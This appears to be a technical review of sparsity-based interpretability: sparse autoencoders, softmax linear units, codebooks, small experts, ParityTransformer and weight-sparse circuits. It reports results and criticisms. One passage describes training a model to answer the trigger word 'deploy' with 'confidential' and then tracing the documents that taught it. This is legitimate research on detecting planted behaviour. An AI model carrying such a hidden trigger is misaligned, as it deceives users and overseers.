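Sparsity reduces the interference that superposition causes. In a layer with 2,048 units, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022. Measuring one feature therefore also picks up a little of every other active feature, and these contributions add up like random noise. With 47 other features active at strength 1, the error is about √(47/2,048), or 0.15, which is small enough to tell whether the measured feature is present. With 2,000 others active, the error is about 0.99, as large as the feature itself.

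Sparsity also shortens the explanation of what a layer represents at one word, from 2,048 mostly small but nonzero numbers to a list of 48 features. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs is also easier to check against its description, since nobody has to decide which weak activations to ignore.

Neither advantage guarantees that a feature will have a clear meaning. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand can still respond to both cats and contracts. But if the dictionary has room for a separate feature for each, combining them has no benefit, so training is less likely to do it.

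### Penalties, limits and thresholds

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. Unfortunately it also shrinks the activations that ought to survive. Suppose a feature has true strength a, and training chooses its activation f to minimise the squared error plus the penalty:

(a − f)² + λf.

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets zero. In a network, the penalty can also fall without any activation becoming zero. Halving a layer's activations and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty and leaves the output unchanged.

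The TopK rule avoids both problems by keeping only the k largest activations. This hard constraint leaves those activations at full size and lets the engineer set the number of active features directly instead of searching for the right λ. But every input gets the same k, whether it is a comma or a technical term. A feature outside the top k also gets no gradient on that input, so a feature that is never in the top k, which researchers call dead, can't improve.

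*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third rule, JumpReLU. Each feature has its own learned threshold. Activations below it become zero, and those above it keep their full value. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it causes no shrinkage, and the number of active features can vary from one token to the next. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training must use an approximate one near each threshold.

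### Softmax linear units

A gentler method makes the units of a layer compete. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the rule that the MLP's units apply. They work at Anthropic, an AI company, and wrote this paper shortly before their study of toy models. Their rule multiplies each unit's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

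SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. The rule turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on a single unit keeps 95% of its length, while one spread evenly over four units keeps 25%. This difference favors aligning features with units during training.

On its own, the rule made prediction much worse. Models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers then added a layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, immediately after the units. With this change, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

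To measure readability, members of the team looked at text passages that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and judged whether a single explanation covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new rule and the normalisation together raised the share of units that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the normalisation alone scored about halfway between the model with both changes and the model with neither, so competition between units accounts for only part of the gain.

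The normalisation probably restored superposition along with performance. When the rule shrinks a feature that is spread over many units, the normalisation can enlarge it again. Elhage and colleagues point out that the softmax's denominator, which produces the competition, cancels out completely:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)),

where LN is the normalisation. The competition therefore changes the activations that people inspect, but not what the next layer receives. One of the researchers also sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. This was an informal check of one unit by someone who knew what to expect, but it fits the larger pattern, in which performance fell when the rule suppressed small activations and recovered when the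 normalisation enlarged them.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The examples that activate a unit most strongly show whether it has one meaning when it is very active, but they are poor evidence of what its weaker activations mean, especially in a design that favours clear meanings at high activation. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore doesn't show that people can predict when the units are active.

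### Sparse autoencoders as the baseline

After this, much of the field left the network alone and fitted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to its activations. An SAE turns an activation vector x into m feature activations and then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m.

Training learns the vectors eᵢ that detect each feature, the directions dᵢ that make up the dictionary, and the constants bᵢ and c. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise

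‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖).

Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction closes the loophole described above, because making f smaller and d longer no longer lowers the penalty.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They had features for subjects as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, and some of these also responded to images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, so the largest had about 12 million live features.

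Explaining 65% of the variance leaves out 35%, and the missing part can affect the network's performance. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, averaged 57.1% on eight benchmarks. The average fell to 47.3% when reconstructions replaced the MLP outputs, and to 33.7% when they replaced the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the second case, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. The variance explained is also a poor guide to this damage. In experiments by He and colleagues, allowing more active features hardly changed the variance explained but generally brought the language model's loss closer to its original value.

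SAEs also give different answers when researchers train them twice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not settle which features are active. A small example shows why. Take a dictionary with four directions in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71).

The point (3, 1) is 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, and also 2.83 times the third plus 1.41 times the fourth. These descriptions have no features in common, but both are exact and use two features, so a limit of two active features doesn't favor either one. Nelson and colleagues show that this ambiguity nearly disappears if the features that occur together are distinct enough and occur in varied combinations. They also propose changes to TopK SAEs that improve both stability and reconstruction. One change allows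 negative activations, so the dictionary doesn't need separate entries for a direction and its opposite.

Sparsity causes a fault called absorption. Suppose a text about a dog contains two properties, "animal" and "dog", each with strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Using a separate feature for each incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent both with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training can therefore build "animal" into the direction for "dog", after which the "animal" feature doesn't activate when the animal is a dog. Its name still fits most examples, but anyone who relies on it will make wrong predictions. He and colleagues suspect that absorption, together with the splitting of broad features into narrower ones, explains why larger dictionaries recovered performance less reliably on attention outputs.

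One response, in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, is to add a wide, sparse layer trained to imitate how an MLP transforms its input. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, these transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs. But they only approximate the MLP, and training them doesn't change how the original network computes.

### Training the dictionary on predictions

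Engineers insert an end-to-end SAE into the network's forward pass, the calculation from input to output, and train it so that the network still predicts well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. This favours dictionary features that affect the output over those that only account for variance in the activations.

Prediction loss can also favour codes that people misread. In a comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report by a researcher working on small experts, a reader gives an example in which one feature alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each feature seems to have one meaning with an occasional exception, but the pair encodes three. Prediction loss rewards such combinations because they carry more information with the same number of active features. The commenter suggests training towards a fixed target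 instead, such as the predictions of a larger model.

The researcher proposes to look for such codes by checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance. That test would also flag the experts for "dragon" and "princess", which occur together because fairy tales contain both. A more informative test would check whether a pair predicts something that neither expert predicts alone.

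### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built the dictionary into the network and retrained the network to work with it. At each chosen point, the network compares its activation vector with every vector, or code, in a list called the codebook. It selects the k codes that point in the most similar directions and passes on their unweighted sum. Each code is either on or off, so the network can't use weak activations of a code to carry hidden information. A codebook of 10,000 codes with k = 1 transmits about 13 bits, while 128 activations stored at four bits each would transmit 512.

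The researchers fine-tuned trained models on the usual prediction loss, plus a term that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Their first test used artificial sequences from a machine with 100 states, each leading to ten possible next states. The network received each state as two separate digits and had only 128 activations per position. With one active code in each codebook, it formed codes for individual states and for combinations of a state and the digit after it, of which there were 686. The state codes identified their states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single units at the same recall. Replacing the MLP layers' codes with those for another state shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to that state.

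But this network, which gives the clearest demonstration of readable codes, was also the one the constraint damaged most. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original. Letting each codebook use 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.8%, but that is far more codes for a person to read.

On Wikipedia text, an ordinary model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41. With codebooks only on the attention heads, and eight active codes for each head, the loss rose to 2.74, about the same as for an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). A version with codebooks only on the MLPs, and 100 active codes in each, had a loss of 3.03.

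Codes detected simple text patterns with over 30% higher average precision than units did, but the comparison favours codes because Tamkin and colleagues had chosen ones that seemed to follow such patterns. The evidence from steering is stronger. Switching on a single football code in each relevant head raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all the codes in those heads raised it to 95%.

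### Experts small enough to read

A mixture of experts splits an MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Designers use it to save computation, but it also makes activations sparse. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that a single unit in such a model often detects a concept almost as well as a probe that uses many units. Single units in ordinary dense models do much worse.

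Each expert in these models is still large enough to handle many unrelated subjects. Park and colleagues therefore gave every layer of their model, Monet, 262,144 very small experts. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so they divided each expert into two halves and stored 512 versions of each half. Each of the 512 × 512 possible pairings makes one expert. Because each expert shares a half with 1,022 others, the experts can't all have independent meanings.

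The performance loss was small. With the same 100 billion tokens of training, the better version of Monet averaged 47.8% on the eight benchmarks at 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 48.4% for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. At about 4 billion parameters, the scores were 51.1% and 52.0%.

The evidence for readability is weaker, since much of it consists of selected examples. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds". It responds to HClO and SO₂, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names for mixtures in a nutrition study. The label fits only roughly, so a person using it to predict the expert's activations would sometimes be wrong.

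In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also enforce sparsity within each expert and route tokens to the experts whose activations will be sparsest. They report that their model makes better predictions than GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and is more interpretable than SAEs.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) reduces each expert to a single unit and removes its nonlinear rule. The router's choice of the top eight experts is then the only nonlinear step. After that choice, the layer multiplies its input by a matrix built from the chosen units. Surprisingly, removing the nonlinear rule also improves prediction. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.2 without the rule and between 20.6 and 21.1 with one. Across four compute budgets, the design was competitive with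 or better than ordinary layers and other mixtures of experts. It needs more memory, because the extra units take up space even when inactive.

Schug interprets such a layer by looking for earlier tokens with similar router weights. In a small model trained on children's stories, the nearest matches for "dog" included other dogs, a kitten, a mouse and a robot. For "wore", there was no close match and no obvious connection. This method gives a reader similar cases to compare, but it doesn't label any single unit. *Interpretable by Construction*, whose prototypes build on Monet, reports that groups of experts specialise in subjects such as code or biomedical text, but single-meaning experts remain a goal.

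### Computing directions instead of storing them

Wide dictionaries add many parameters when they are put in every layer. If a layer has 2,048 activations and 32,768 features, the vectors for detecting and writing the features contain 134 million numbers. Across 24 layers this comes to 3.2 billion, in a model that otherwise has 1.3 billion parameters. Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer stores none of these vectors and instead calculates each one from the feature's index when it is used.

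The calculation starts by writing the number in binary. Each coordinate of the hidden state has a fixed mask, a row of bits that selects some positions in the binary number. If an even number of the selected bits are 1, the coordinate gets a plus sign, and if an odd number are, it gets a minus sign. Here is a small case with four coordinates and the features 6 and 14, which are 0110 and 1110 in binary:

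| Mask for the coordinate | Selected ones in 0110 | Sign | Selected ones in 1110 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | + | 1 | − |
| 0110 | 2 | + | 2 | + |
| 1011 | 1 | − | 2 | + |
| 0011 | 1 | − | 1 | − |

The signs differ in two of the four coordinates, so the inner product is zero. In general, if two directions have d coordinates of size 1/√d and their signs differ in Δ places, their inner product is

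1 − 2Δ/d.

The masks therefore have to make every pair of directions differ in about half their coordinates. Random masks usually achieve this, but among half a billion pairs the worst inner product would probably be around 0.13. Mack and colleagues took better masks from the theory of error-correcting codes, following a suggestion from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. A theorem in number theory limits the difference between matching and differing signs to 2√d over all but one of the coordinates. In the last coordinate, every direction has a plus sign. Together these guarantee that no inner product is larger in size than

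2/√d + 1/d,

which is 0.064 for d = 1,024 and 0.045 for d = 2,048. At the larger size, masks of 22 bits can define more than 4 million directions and take up less than 6 kilobytes. The first d features are an exception to the calculation. They are simply the individual coordinates, and their inner product with any computed direction is exactly 1/√d in size.

This limits overlap between features much as a distinguishability rule limits overlap between fuzzy sets, but it applies only to pairs, so small overlaps can add up. With 48 features active at strength 1, interference could reach 47 × 0.045, about twice the strength of the feature being read, though it is typically the 0.15 calculated earlier.

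The directions are fixed, but the features only gain meaning as the rest of the network learns to write useful information along them. Mack and colleagues assume that any nearly orthogonal dictionary will lead to readable features if the network must use it sparsely, so they chose one that graphics processors can compute quickly.

### The search for active features

Comparing each hidden state with every direction would still be slow, so the model searches in stages. In the three-level version of the smaller model, which has 1,024 coordinates, it first keeps the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values. Each of these has 256 children at the next level. The model scores those 4,096 candidates and keeps 32, then scores their 8,192 children and keeps 64. It ends up with 112 active features after scoring about 12,000 of the 131,072 directions.

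A child's binary number is its parent's with certain bits flipped, so its direction is the parent's with certain signs flipped. The same 256 sign patterns apply to every parent, so the processor can score each parent's children with the same small matrix. The tree is otherwise arbitrary, so "dog" need not be a child of "animal". A feature can't become active unless at least one of its parents was selected, however well it fits the input.

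In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features died during training. Mack and colleagues address this by comparing each score with that feature's own history, subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Suppose feature A usually scores 5, give or take 1, and now scores 5.5, while feature B usually scores 0.2, give or take 0.1, and now scores 0.5. Their standardised scores are 0.5 and 3, so the model selects B. This eliminated dead features in those experiments without forcing every feature to be active equally often. The usual remedy in a mixture of experts is to push all the experts towards equal use, which is unsuitable here because many real properties are rare and their features should be active only rarely.

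An active feature can be positive or negative, and the two signs usually have unrelated meanings. Such a feature is technically polysemantic, but because its sign is visible, Mack and colleagues count each feature as two.

### What the ParityTransformer costs

The larger ParityTransformer, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens. A dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after 3 billion. The ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as much text and took 1.22 times as long per token, so its training took about 8 times as long. The smaller ParityTransformer, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as much text as its dense counterpart and took 1.47 times as long per token, so its training took about 14 times as long.

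Mack and colleagues estimate "8 to 14 times" for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the upper figure matches the smaller model. That figure may also be too low, because they stopped the small dense model partway through a 10-billion-token training schedule, before its learning rate had fully decayed. A large dense model stopped early in the same way needed 6.8 billion tokens to reach a similar loss, more than twice as many as the model that completed its schedule. The three-level version of the small model also takes 2.06 times as long per token as the dense model, which would bring its total training time to about 19 times the dense model's.

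Ordinary TopK dictionaries in every layer were even slower, taking 3.15 times as long per token as the dense model at the larger size and 16.4 times as long in the three-level version of the smaller model.

### How its features compare with SAEs

For most of the comparisons with SAEs, Mack and colleagues used a version of the larger model with two extra training terms, one to encourage selective features and one to reduce reconstruction error. Its loss was slightly higher, at 2.842. They compared it with SAEs fitted to a dense model, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries to protect general features. They took the scores from SAEBench, a collection of automated tests.

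| Test | Better when | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with a few features | Higher | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Predicting activations from a description | Higher | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Absorption | Lower | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The low absorption makes sense because training can't tilt the direction for "dog" towards "animal" when both directions are fixed and nearly at right angles. But the ParityTransformer did worse than both SAEs on the second test, which comes closest to the definition of a readable feature. It also did worse on two other tests, which SAEBench doesn't recommend for models under 2 billion parameters because the results are too noisy.

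Changing one, two or four of the 48 active features flipped the answer more often with the ParityTransformer's built-in features than with any of four kinds of SAE. The three tasks were naming the person who receives an object, choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation, and completing a year so that a war ends after it begins. The comparison wasn't quite even, because one edit in the ParityTransformer could replace one feature with another, while one edit in an SAE changed only one feature's activation. The task with years also had at most 23 usable pairs of prompts.

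They also steered the models towards 100 concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, and its text stayed fluent under stronger steering. Both effects were tiny, since the rating instructions defined 0.5 as "very subtle hints" of the concept. They used the method that suited each model best, steering the ParityTransformer at several layers and the dense model at one.

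In another test, the researchers trained the smaller ParityTransformer to respond to the word "deploy" with "confidential", then used its features to search for the documents that had taught it to do so. Its features worked about as well as those of SAEs fitted to the same model, though both had low precision. Using the built-in features avoided the need to train a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers.

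Mack and colleagues say that the bottleneck leaves no hidden channel into the MLP, and this is true of the information it selects. Like softmax linear units, the design rescales what it passes on, but rescaling can't bring back a feature that the search has set to zero. The guarantee doesn't extend to attention, which reads the residual stream directly because adding a bottleneck there made the features harder to interpret. The MLP is also still dense. A person can list the 48 features that enter it, but each one can affect thousands of units, and tracing those effects would require most of the connections to be zero.

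## Training with most weights set to zero

To find out what a feature does inside a network, a person has to follow its connections, and each unit in an ordinary network has thousands. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train language models in which nearly all of these connections have a weight of zero. They aim to make the model's circuits readable, where a circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each unit keeps a few dozen connections.

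### How the training works

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict the next token of Python code. Each training step keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes an update for all four, so a zeroed weight can return if one update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight.

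Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero. The number allowed then falls steadily over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A looser limit allows about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. The model keeps one dense table, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone. People can read this table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

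Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty on a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero weights. It gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, and a strong penalty often switched off all the weights, after which the model stopped learning.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages spreading a feature over many channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. Suppose one unit writes a feature to the stream and three later units read it. If the feature occupies one channel, this takes four weights. If it is spread over ten channels, each of the four units needs ten weights, or 40 in all. An ordinary network has the extra 36 weights available anyway, but a sparse network has to take them from other computations. The limit also rules out most rotations of a layer, which leave an ordinary network's loss unchanged but would fill a sparse network's weight matrices with nonzero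 entries.

### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must choose whether to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", and the right choice depends on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string.

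They divide the network into nodes and edges. A node is an MLP unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, a search assigns every node a number between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive numbers work normally, while the others stay frozen at their average activation over the training text. The search adjusts the numbers to minimise

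task loss + c × (number of working nodes),

where c sets the price of a node. The researchers then take the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

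But the size is a count of edges, which gives sparse models an automatic advantage. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse one has perhaps a handful, even if both need the same 20 nodes. The 16-fold figure doesn't by itself show that the sparse model uses fewer nodes.

### How a model closes a quotation

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one unit is positive on either kind of opening quote. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so its sign indicates the type of quote.

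An attention head in a later layer combines the outputs of two units, one that detects quotes and one that gives their type. Attention heads compare a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copy values from the positions that match best. In this head, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the type unit. If query and key multiply to 6 at the opening quote and to 0 at 20 other tokens, the softmax gives the opening quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or 95%, of the attention. The head therefore copies the type almost unchanged to the last position, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

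Gao and colleagues tested parts of this account on all kinds of code. Replacing the query with a true constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147, so the constant preserves about four-fifths of the query's contribution. One node that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a good example and say that others are less consistent. The task uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network.

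### Predicting a failure

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It had 7 nodes and 4 edges after the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this channel over the text so far by attending about equally to every token, and the average indicates nesting depth. A second head makes two brackets more likely only if the average is high enough.

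Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. Two among 80 tokens give only 0.025, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and the unpruned model did close long nested lists with a single bracket. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by placing an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

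This is the study's best evidence that someone has understood a feature, because the prediction concerned new inputs and the whole network. But Gao and colleagues had to know the task to find the circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit from the weights alone.

The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is less certain. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there.

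### Scale, cost and mixed features

Sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions. Its larger matrices offer more places to put those weights, and each unit has fewer nonzero weights. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and lose most of their speed on scattered ones. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and say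 the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

In the more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though less than in dense models. Some nodes, such as the channel for nesting depth, also carry information in how strongly they activate, so a description of when they are active is incomplete. To see how common this is, the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a switch with only two values. The circuits often still worked, but the results were noisy, and the replacement generally worked less well with sparser weights. By this measure, making the weights sparser can shrink a circuit but make its individual nodes harder to describe.

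### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI sees two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to find more efficient methods of training for interpretability, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on extraction with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention block and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back.

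The training loss includes the usual prediction loss, the translation error, and the error of mixed runs. In a mixed run, one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. The output should match the dense model's. With L layers there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the models, so training uses only runs that switch once.

They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel for quote type, changed it from "double" to "single", and used the bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, to a channel for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Two hand-picked edits are weak evidence, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

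Without a bridge, it is unclear whether a sparse and a dense model solve a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models at several levels of sparsity to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. The circuits' attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but largely because a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

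Other researchers skip the sparse model and make a dense one sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB.

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, acts as a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few. The researchers factored all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 model this way, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The resulting model reached a loss of 3.44 after 21 million tokens, while a model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights took 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. The 21 million tokens don't include those used to train GPT-2 originally. Both models had about a third as many nonzero weights as the original GPT-2, far more than one in 1,000.

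*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention sparse instead of the weights. Models of up to 7 billion parameters keep their original loss with about 0.4% of their attention connections, and some circuits have up to 100 times fewer edges. Dense models may also be less tangled than they seem. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that the MLP units of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

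### Are the circuits faithful?

A faithful circuit performs the task the way the full network does. Small size and low loss don't guarantee this, because the search selects for both. In early 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, measuring circuit size in nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks. On a third task, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

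Closer tests were less encouraging. One task, choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person, took a circuit of about 10 nodes. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" for men and "when" for women, a rule the network had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of these right. This can happen because there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and for almost any simple behaviour, some of those choices will produce it.

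Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node was positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head attended to the person's name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded to almost nothing except names.

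A circuit can also fail on prompts that the full network gets right. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". A model can get this right by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The search used only prompts with one man and one woman, where both rules work. When both people had the same gender, the full network was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability on these prompts.

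Normalisation layers help explain why so few nodes can suffice. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the right answer, in a vector of length 20. After rescaling, the answer has a strength of 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning leaves one of these nodes and shrinks the vector to length 2, the strength is still 0.5, so one node can seem to be enough where the full network used ten. Fixing the rescaling at the full network's values made the circuits much larger. This change improved the circuits' behaviour on the same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

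The replication differed from the original in an important way, because it set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. Zeroing usually gives smaller circuits. The replication's author thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The original circuits may therefore be more faithful than the replication's, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not fully faithful. Their circuits fail a strict test that allows replacing the activation of any supposedly irrelevant node with a value it takes on other text. The replication's author concludes that the pruning is flawed, and that the results are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The criticism also doesn't undermine the long-list prediction, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the unpruned network.

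Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, corrected several of these faults in a study of image classifiers. The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions instead of the correct labels, normalisation could not amplify the surviving nodes, and the comparison covered only circuits that matched their networks equally well. When Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained classifier's weights, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights respectively, but slightly more nodes, about 15.8% of the network instead of 15.0%. The circuits had fewer edges only because the network did, not because they had become simpler.

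Zhang also showed that such circuits can reflect real structure in a network. In networks with 70% of their weights removed and no retraining, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning after training only removes parts of a computation that is already dense. Zhang didn't train a sparse classifier from scratch, so this remains a hypothesis.

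### One weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to remove a single weight and keep the rest of the network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this to test whether a short description can specify when a weight matters across all kinds of training text, not just one task. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

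To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Let L₀ be the network's normal loss, L₋ its loss without the weight, L_in its loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, and L_out its loss with the weight restored everywhere else. Then

recovery = (L₋ − L_in) / (L₋ − L₀),

inverse = (L₋ − L_out) / (L₋ − L₀),

and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. If restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs 90% of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere repairs 15%, the score is 0.85. A rule passes with a score of at least 0.75, provided that it applies to no more than half of all positions. Without that condition, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

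The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new samples of text, and a weight passes only if its average score is reliably above the threshold. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The two models trained on stories come from the replication and have the same architecture.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
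| Sparse, simple stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

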